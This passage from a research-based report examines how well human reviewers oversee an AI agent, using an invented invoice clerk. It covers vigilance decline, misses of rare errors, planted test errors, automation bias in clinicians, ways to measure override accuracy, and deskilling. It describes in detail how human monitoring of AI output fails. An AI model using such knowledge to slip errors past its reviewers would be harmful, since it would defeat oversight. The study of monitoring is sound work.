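The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues think that when abnormalities are rare, people become more cautious about calling an ambiguous image abnormal and stop searching sooner. On the standard model of such decisions, readers who missed 30 per cent of cancers only because they had become more cautious would have cut their false alarms from 27 to about 10 per cent. Their rate was still 20 per cent, so they had probably also become worse at telling images with cancer from those without, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly.

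The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and their decisions affected no patients. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because having no patients at stake might be expected to make readers less careful.

Feedback may also affect how much rarity raises the miss rate. In a May 2026 poster, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox found the effect among 106 people who were told after each search whether they were right, but not reliably among 98 who weren't. If that holds outside the laboratory, the clerk might be less affected than Wolfe's participants, since nobody tells her what she has missed. The radiologists, however, missed more cancers in the clinic even though they too weren't told right away which ones they had missed.

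### Whether a better agent makes oversight worse

These findings, mostly those on rare targets, give some support to Passi and Singh's argument that reliable agents are harder to oversee. But a company should care more about how many errors get through than about the share the clerk misses. The table shows both for the invented agent before and after an upgrade.

| | Serious errors a week | Share the clerk catches | Errors that get through |
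|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Large improvement, clerk stops noticing | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Moderate improvement, clerk gets worse | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Moderate improvement, clerk gets much worse | 5 | 20% | 4 |

If the new agent makes fewer errors than the clerk used to miss, the company has fewer uncaught errors even if she catches nothing. If the improvement is smaller, whether uncaught errors fall depends on how much worse she gets at catching them.

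In the mammogram study, the share of cancers that readers missed rose far less than the number of cancers fell. In 1,000 images, readers would miss 60 of 500 cancers at the laboratory rates and 3 of 10 at the clinic rates.

Results from a phone game are less reassuring. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players inspected luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If those rates held exactly at the two limits, players searching 10,000 bags would miss 8 of the 100 items that appear 1 per cent of the time and 11 of the 15 that appear 0.15 per cent of the time. They would miss more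 items in total at the lower rate, even though the items were almost seven times rarer.

The game resembles the clerk's work in how rarely the targets appear, since ten serious errors in 1,000 invoices is 1 per cent and one is 0.1 per cent. But the players' rare items competed for attention with common ones, so the players were more like a clerk who keeps finding duplicate bills and no longer thinks of forged bank details.

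An upgrade can also leave the company worse off if the remaining errors are more expensive. The three errors before the upgrade cost 2,000 pounds each, or 6,000 in total, so two errors would cost more only if they averaged over 3,000. The company can also end up worse off if it trusts the better agent with more work. If the agent makes 2 errors in every 1,000 invoices but now handles 5,000 a week, and the clerk catches none, 10 errors get through each week.

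After upgrading an agent, a company shouldn't assume that the clerk will still catch the same share of errors, though this isn't a good reason to keep a worse agent. If she now catches none, the company should change how she reviews the agent's work or spend the money for those reviews on something else.

### Planting known mistakes

Telling people to concentrate doesn't seem to work. Mackworth found that urging his watchers to be especially attentive had no effect. People also have little voluntary control over the rare-target effect, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Most airports instead make targets less rare, using software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of about 1 to 4 per cent of real bags. The screener learns at once whether she caught it, and her employer gets a record of her detection rate.

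A planted error has to look real, or people learn to spot the fakes. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a study in which 83 screeners inspected 600 X-ray images with planted threats from a large European airport, each shown with and without its threat. About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found badly aligned threats more easily, but the effect was small. Without those flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7.

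Planting errors is popular, but whether it keeps people attentive is uncertain. The mammogram study planted cancers too, raising their frequency from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and the radiologists still missed 30 per cent of them, though they got no immediate feedback when they missed one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies in the laboratory. Only one, giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped them find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

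The invented company could try such a burst by starting each review session with a few minutes of practice invoices, half of them wrong, and showing the clerk at once what she missed. But the extra false alarms might cost more than she saves by catching more errors. In the earlier example, she reads the source evidence for 192 payments a week, which contain about 1.3 serious errors. Suppose the burst had the same effect on her as on the radiologists in the laboratory, so that she caught 18 percentage points more of the errors and stopped 7 points more of the correct payments. She would catch an extra 0.23 errors a week, saving about 460 pounds, but wrongly stop 13 more payments, costing about 670 pounds at 50 pounds each. The burst would save money only if a wrongly stopped payment cost less than about 35 pounds, so the company would first need a quick way to settle doubtful cases.

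Planting errors in live work also creates practical problems. If the clerk approves a planted payment, the payment system must not send the money. Evans and colleagues had to invent patients' names and records and keep the test cases out of official results, which they found challenging.

People may also resent being tested with planted errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such tests for people who oversee agents, and suggest that missing an error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge the reviewers' performance. A clerk who expects a reprimand for each missed error has a reason to query everything, including correct work.

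### Short sessions with no other work

Breaks have helped people stay attentive in laboratory experiments. Mackworth's watchers recovered some or all of their lost performance after a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But the professional screeners detected threats equally well with and without breaks. Those without breaks reported more distress, which may be reason enough to provide breaks.

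Resting for ten minutes after every 20 would take a third of the clerk's paid time. Rotating between tasks avoids most of that lost time. After their 20 minutes of X-ray images, European screeners may move to another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand. The invented clerk could similarly split her eight weekly hours of oversight into 24 sessions of 20 minutes, about five a day, and do her other work in between.

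She should not do that other work during a session. People in the flight simulator watched the gauges well when they had no other tasks, but neglected them when they had two. Short, undivided sessions therefore address both fading attention and complacency, and they require little extra effort beyond switching between tasks. Neither set of experiments tested this combination in an office, and the errors would still be rare.

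### Handing the task back for a while

Another way to interrupt monitoring is to make the person do the automated task by hand. In a second experiment in the 1992 report, another 24 people did three flight tasks. For most of them, the software took over one task for ten minutes and then returned it, four times. When they got the task back, they did it no worse, so frequent handovers did not seem to harm performance. But they noticed only 25 to 50 per cent of the automation's small lapses, depending on the task. The experiment did not test whether handovers made people better at monitoring.

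In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than before.

If the invented clerk spent ten minutes a week on the exercise, she would read about 13 fewer of her 192 payments. She would still find more errors overall if the exercise raised the share she spots from 80 per cent to more than 86. That is plausible if the benefit lasts all week, but the experiment followed people only for the rest of the session. Repeating the exercise every day would take 50 minutes a week, and she would then find fewer errors than before even if she spotted every one in the payments she still had time to read. Daily exercises would have to be justified as practice in doing the work unaided.

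### Asking for the person's view first

People tend to agree with an answer they see before they have formed their own. One remedy is to make the clerk record a decision before the screen shows the agent's. For a change of bank details, she would see the old details, the new ones and the supplier's email, then choose "accept" or "query" before seeing the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues note that this also leaves a record of her independent judgement.

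The most direct evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people made decisions with help from an AI system. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, ask to see it or wait for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. A company that chooses its review screen based on users' preferences may therefore choose the one that makes them least careful.

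The extra step also takes time. If it added 15 seconds to each decision about the payments the clerk samples, she could read 144 a week instead of 192. Those 144 would contain about 0.96 serious errors. She already finds about 1.02 a week, so she would find fewer even with perfect judgement.

The method suits approval gates better, because she has to decide every one of those requests anyway. The extra step takes 28 minutes for the week's 112 requests. In that time she could read 37 sampled payments and find about 0.2 errors on average. Four serious errors reach the gates each week, and she catches 70 per cent of them. The step is worthwhile if it raises that to more than 75 per cent, assuming all errors do equal harm.

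### Adding a second reader

In the mammogram study, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found 7 of those 15, and at least one found each of the other 8. A second person might therefore catch much of what the first misses, although the laboratory readers had the advantage of knowing that cancers were common.

Direct tests of using two people have had mixed results. In a laboratory version of mammogram reading, having two people do the search significantly reduced misses. But working in pairs did not help when Wolfe and colleagues tried it as one of their seven remedies. A second reader adds little if both people overlook the same things or if each relies on the other to be careful.

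Even if the two readers err independently, the second may be more useful elsewhere. Suppose a colleague repeats the invented clerk's review of the 112 approval requests, which takes another 5.6 hours. If each catches 70 per cent of the errors, together they catch 91 per cent, or about 0.8 more errors a week than the clerk would alone. In the same 5.6 hours, the colleague could check the source evidence for 448 payments that nobody has read and find about 2.4 errors. Repeating the review is better only if errors in the approval requests cost nearly three times as much as errors in the unread payments. Some errors, such as a forged change of bank details, might cost that much.

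The two people could also look for different things. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which searchers who divided the target types between them missed fewer rare targets than people who each looked for every type. At the invented company, one person could check only whether the account belongs to the supplier, and the other only whether the goods arrived.

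## Check whether approvals and overrides are right

Even an attentive clerk will sometimes approve a bad payment or stop a good one, and her employer needs to know how often she does each. Overrides are easiest to count because the software already records them. But the count combines overrides that stop an error with *false overrides*, in which she overrides something the agent got right. It also leaves out the errors she approved.

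Every decision belongs in one of four groups. Suppose two reviewers at the invented company each examine the same 1,000 invoices, 10 of which the agent got seriously wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught | 7 | 3 |
| Error missed | 3 | 7 |
| Correct work accepted | 960 | 980 |
| Correct work overridden | 30 | 10 |
| *Share of overrides that are right* | 19% | 23% |
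| *Share of all decisions that are right* | 96.7% | 98.3% |

The careful reviewer overrides 37 invoices and is right about 7 (19 per cent), while the tired reviewer overrides 13 and is right about 3 (23 per cent). A manager who checked only their overrides would prefer the tired reviewer, even though that reviewer lets through more than twice as many errors. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because someone who approved every invoice unread would score 99 per cent, higher than either reviewer.

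A high override rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careful either. A person who stopped 37 invoices at random would have the same rate as the careful reviewer but would catch only about one error every three weeks.

Two other figures, the detection rate and the share of correct work overridden, do distinguish good reviewing from bad. The careful reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and overrides about 3 per cent of correct work, while the tired one catches 30 per cent and overrides about 1 per cent. Neither figure changes just because the agent makes more or fewer mistakes, but the share of overrides that are right does. If the agent improved to one serious error a week and the careful reviewer worked exactly as before, only about 2 per cent of her overrides would be right.

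Ordinary records do not show the detection rate, and a spot check may not help much. Suppose a colleague thoroughly rechecks 100 of the payments that each reviewer approved. The colleague would find no errors about 72 per cent of the time for the careful reviewer and 47 per cent of the time for the tired one, so an error-free sample is weak evidence about either reviewer. This is another reason to use planted errors.

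### When overriding helps

Overriding helps when the errors it corrects would have cost more than the ones it introduces:

net benefit = errors caught × cost of an error − false overrides × cost of a false override

If a serious error costs 2,000 pounds and a wrongly stopped payment costs 50, the careful reviewer saves 14,000 − 1,500, or 12,500 pounds a week. The tired reviewer saves 6,000 − 500, or 5,500. The careful reviewer catches 4 more errors but wrongly stops 20 more payments, so she saves more as long as an error costs more than five times as much as a wrongly stopped payment.

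The same reasoning gives the share of overrides that must be right for overriding to be worthwhile:

minimum share = cost of a false override ÷ (cost of a false override + cost of an error)

Here the minimum is 50 ÷ 2,050, or 2.4 per cent, and both reviewers easily exceed it. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the minimum rises to 50 per cent and both reviewers do harm. The agent alone makes 10 mistakes, but the company would end up with 33 with the careful reviewer and 17 with the tired one.

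These formulas assume that an override leads to the right result. If the clerk notices a wrong amount and types in another wrong amount, she has detected the error without correcting it.

### Expert reviews of drug-alert overrides

Hospitals have asked experts to review overrides to find out how many are right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of prescribers who overrode drug-safety warnings. In the studies that assessed the overrides, pharmacists, doctors or nurses usually compared the prescriber's reasons with published guidelines. They considered 29 to 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63 to 100 per cent for allergy warnings and 0 to 95 per cent for warnings about drug interactions.

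The override rate was a poor guide to how often overrides were appropriate. In one of the studies, prescribers overrode 96 per cent of alerts, and the reviewer considered about 85 per cent of the overrides appropriate. In another, on warnings about kidney function, prescribers overrode 78 per cent of alerts, but only 29 per cent of the sampled overrides were appropriate. That study, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, also compared the 25 most frequent overriders with everyone else. The frequent overriders dismissed 95 per cent of the warnings, compared with 79 per cent for the rest, but their overrides were only slightly less often appropriate.

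Inappropriate overrides can be dangerous. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers considered 338 of 496 (68 per cent) overrides of drug-interaction warnings appropriate. The rest put patients at greater risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

The reviewers in these studies usually agreed with one another, but agreement is easier when everyone applies the same written criteria. One of the most common reasons prescribers gave was "will monitor", which justifies an override only if someone then does the monitoring. The invented clerk should give reasons a colleague can verify, such as "supplier confirmed the old account by telephone at 10.15".

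Reviewing only overrides leaves out the alerts that doctors accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covered 200 overridden and 182 accepted alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all unread would have been right 93 per cent of the time.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

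A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already made a decision, but an agent's recommendation often comes before the reviewer has decided and can lead her to a mistake she would not have made alone.

In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, the suggestions were wrong far more often than in clinical use, and no patient depended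 on the result.

A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. Similarly, the hypothetical clerk may examine a payment less carefully because the agent has not marked it as doubtful.

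Training does not fully protect people against wrong advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. They worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

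About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss on the three cases with errors was probably closer to 28 points, because both groups received sound advice on the other three. Every doctor had taken the training, so we cannot tell from the trial whether it helped.

A person who agrees with wrong advice may have been wrong anyway. To find out, researchers need to know what she thought without the advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether the person's own judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns instead of four.

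Knowing how people judged a case without the AI can change the conclusion. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI system gave the wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. They changed from right to wrong in only 12, which suggests less automation bias than the 93 matches alone would. Advice had a worse effect in another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Experts switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 readings, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse.

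*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how evidence affects these decisions. Forty-six doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

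When CORA was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a doctor who was already wavering might have been more willing to see support in them. Still, the result suggests that showing the clerk source evidence could mislead her. For example, a genuine purchase order for a similar delivery could persuade her to accept a wrong match.

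### Clinician plus AI against AI alone

CORA helped the doctors, but it would have been right more often without them. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, but they ended with a wrong answer in 67 where CORA was right.

Randomised trials with language models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, alongside their usual reference works. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) customised GPT-4 to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on any disagreements. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues,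 2026) showed doctors suggestions from GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. The scores are comparable only within each row.

| Study | Doctors | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

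In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's view first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first. The difference was not statistically significant. Neither group's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone, which the paper gives as both 87 and 90 per cent. Asking the clerk for her view first might therefore not improve her decisions when the agent's advice is good. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it did not test whether giving her view first would protect her from wrong advice.

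In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, doctors lost much of the potential benefit of GPT-5's advice by rejecting good advice. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases that the doctor had first got wrong, but the doctor corrected only 85 of them. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after bad advice. This is weaker evidence that doctors resist bad advice than it seems, because the 69 apparently include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

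These results fit a wider pattern. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), for example, people trying to detect deception were right only 76 per cent of the time, even with help from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time.

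Campagner and colleagues' definitions explain why this happens. Suppose people never change an answer on which they and the machine agree. The pair then beats the machine alone only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces by rejecting right answers. As the machine improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. In their clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", where a machine's large advantage over people discouraged them from correcting it.

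### The case for keeping human correction

People may still be useful as reviewers. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people helped by AI did better than people alone in 85 per cent of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. That matters where a person must make the final decision, though it doesn't show that a person helped by AI does better than the AI alone.

Some human-AI teams have also been more accurate than the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model were more accurate than either the model or students without it. In a quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams got 81.7 per cent of questions right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on the team and little more than a third for people alone. Only 7.7 per cent of the teams' final answers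 differed from both of the available AI answers, so people may have contributed mainly by choosing between the two.

Experiments usually give every wrong answer the same weight, so the person's overrides must be right more than half the time to improve accuracy. With the invented company's costs, overrides save money if more than 2.4 per cent of them are right. The clerk could therefore make the decisions less accurate overall and still save the company a great deal of money.

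Experiments also tend to give the person and the machine the same written case. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that their cases were tidier than real clinical records. The clerk can telephone a supplier and get information that the agent may not have. Campagner and colleagues found that a person and a machine together could outperform either one alone, despite automation bias, if they tended to make different mistakes.

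Another way to benefit from different mistakes is to keep the judgements separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated and the two people are equally accurate, the published formula implies that this beats the AI alone when

AI's odds of being right < (each person's odds of being right)²

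A person who is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Squaring those odds gives 16 to 1, so the arrangement beats any AI system that is right less than about 94 per cent of the time. For an AI system that is right 99 per cent of the time, each person would have to be right about 91 per cent of the time. The formula again treats all mistakes as equally serious.

Another option is to send people only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar proposed this for radiology after a study in which AI help gave 227 radiologists no average benefit because they gave its advice too little weight. But people still need a way to judge the difficult cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had answered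 76 of them incorrectly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, but produced no statistically significant gain where it was wrong.

The evidence against letting people correct a machine is therefore strongest when the person is less accurate than the machine and reconsiders every case using the same information. It is weaker when the person has other information and can stop serious errors.

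### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

The medical studies mostly compare answers, so they reveal little about what people do while they check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the checking itself. It began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, some of whom had stopped checking the AI's work and didn't realise it until an obvious failure.

They then asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to each write six short functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the mandatory automatic checks missed in two, and visibly failed those checks in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the requirements and question the agent.

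Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. The 43 failures happened at different stages:

| Where the checking broke down | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| The participant added a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
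| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants had tested nothing specific to the task. An activity log would still have looked reassuring, because participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from total charges but ignored the refunds. Asking the agent to "check" the code might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Participants resolved the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they had produced evidence that could reveal it.

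Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had resolved a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had resolved the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they resolved.

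Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so a long review doesn't prove that someone checked well. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate whether they caught it.

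The seven advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of their silent defects, compared with 17 per cent for the six beginners. But people with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others.

Participants also improved after seeing how they had done on the first three tasks. They resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they were better at recognising the evidence and fixing the defect. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

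A visible failure may have made people check better for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the second group contained only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved 39 per cent. If the benefit had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen to about that level, so the 9 per cent may partly reflect chance.

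The overall detection rate may not apply elsewhere. It varied from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, and one participant said the low stakes had reduced their effort. Dissanayake and colleagues also do not report how often people broke correct code, so the more thorough checkers may have made more false overrides.

### Which signals to use

The best way to judge a reviewer is to see how she handles invoices whose correct treatment the company already knows. The set must include correct invoices, or a reviewer who stops everything will get a perfect score. It must also include enough errors, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run would still catch at least 7 in a set with only 10 about one time in six. Complaints can reveal some missed errors, but a supplier who is paid twice may not complain.

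Review time is most useful as evidence when it is very short. If the invoice, order and delivery note take 45 seconds to read, a reviewer who approves after 4 seconds cannot have read all three. The company could look for a pattern of such approvals, but setting a minimum review time would only encourage people to wait before clicking.

The company can also record whether the clerk made a relevant check. It should first write down which check would expose each serious kind of error. For a forged change of bank details, that means calling the telephone number already on file, because rereading the email could just make the forgery more convincing. For goods the company has sent back, it means opening the returns record. This measure can still overstate the clerk's performance, since she may open the right record and misread it.

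Confidence ratings, clicks and messages to the agent should not count as evidence of good oversight. Sánchez suggests studying override rates as a possible safety indicator but notes that nobody has validated them as one. A sudden fall from 37 overrides a week to 13 would be a good reason to investigate. The agent might have improved or the clerk might have stopped reading, and the company would need her results on known errors to tell which.

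## Keep the skills that judging and taking over require

The hypothetical clerk may also do worse on known errors because she no longer knows how to judge an invoice. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had. Her employer should distinguish it from two other losses, because each needs a different remedy.

| Loss | What it looks like in the invented company | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
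| Practised skill fades | A clerk who used to recognise forged invoices no longer can | Regular practice |
| Skill never forms | A trainee who has only approved the agent's work has never traced a double payment | Learning to do the work by hand |
| Current knowledge goes out of date | The clerk can settle a disputed delivery but doesn't know that this supplier has one | Handling some current cases |

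The case most like the clerk's comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. So office skills can fade, at least over ten years. For shorter periods, the best-known evidence is from medicine.

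### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The system ran only on some days, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors performed without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

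| Period | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, which cover 1,443 examinations without AI. Detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which was statistically significant. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it occurred in all four centres.

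But lost skill does not easily explain the bottom row, and something else may have lowered the detection rate for every patient. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI of this kind raised detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. In their study, however, doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

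The patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Doctors may also have worked faster, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out the missing times and thinks that differences between the patients probably remain despite the adjustment. Chance may have contributed too. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if those early results had been unusually good.

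Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. They had been qualified for nearly 28 years on average, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to drift for other reasons in only three months. That argument counts just as much against forgetting. They also suggest that people who get used to AI systems like this become less motivated and less focused when working without them.

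The doctors were also still doing 47 per cent of their examinations without AI. If AI did make them worse, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp, which may or may not be an adenoma).

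| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Without it, they were no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly in any phase. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same.

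The trial is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss large enough to matter. The 95 per cent interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary learning over its three and a half years could have hidden some decline. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

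The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result looks more like reduced effort than lost ability. Reduced effort would still matter to the invented company, because its agent runs every day and the clerk has to judge invoices while it is running.

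Sánchez classifies the Polish finding as a signal, meaning it rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations. That seems right. A company should measure the risk, but it can't use 6 points as a forecast.

### Skill decay in simulated plants

Process-control researchers have studied forgetting more directly, by training people and retesting them after a delay. In *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank taught people a fixed sequence of steps for starting up a simulated waste-water treatment plant, then tested them again about two weeks later. People who had one of four kinds of refresher in between, including practice on the simulator, retained more than people who had none. The result supports refreshers for procedures that people rarely use, such as what to do when the agent is down. However, people who learned a procedure in one session may forget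 it much faster than a clerk who has followed it for years.

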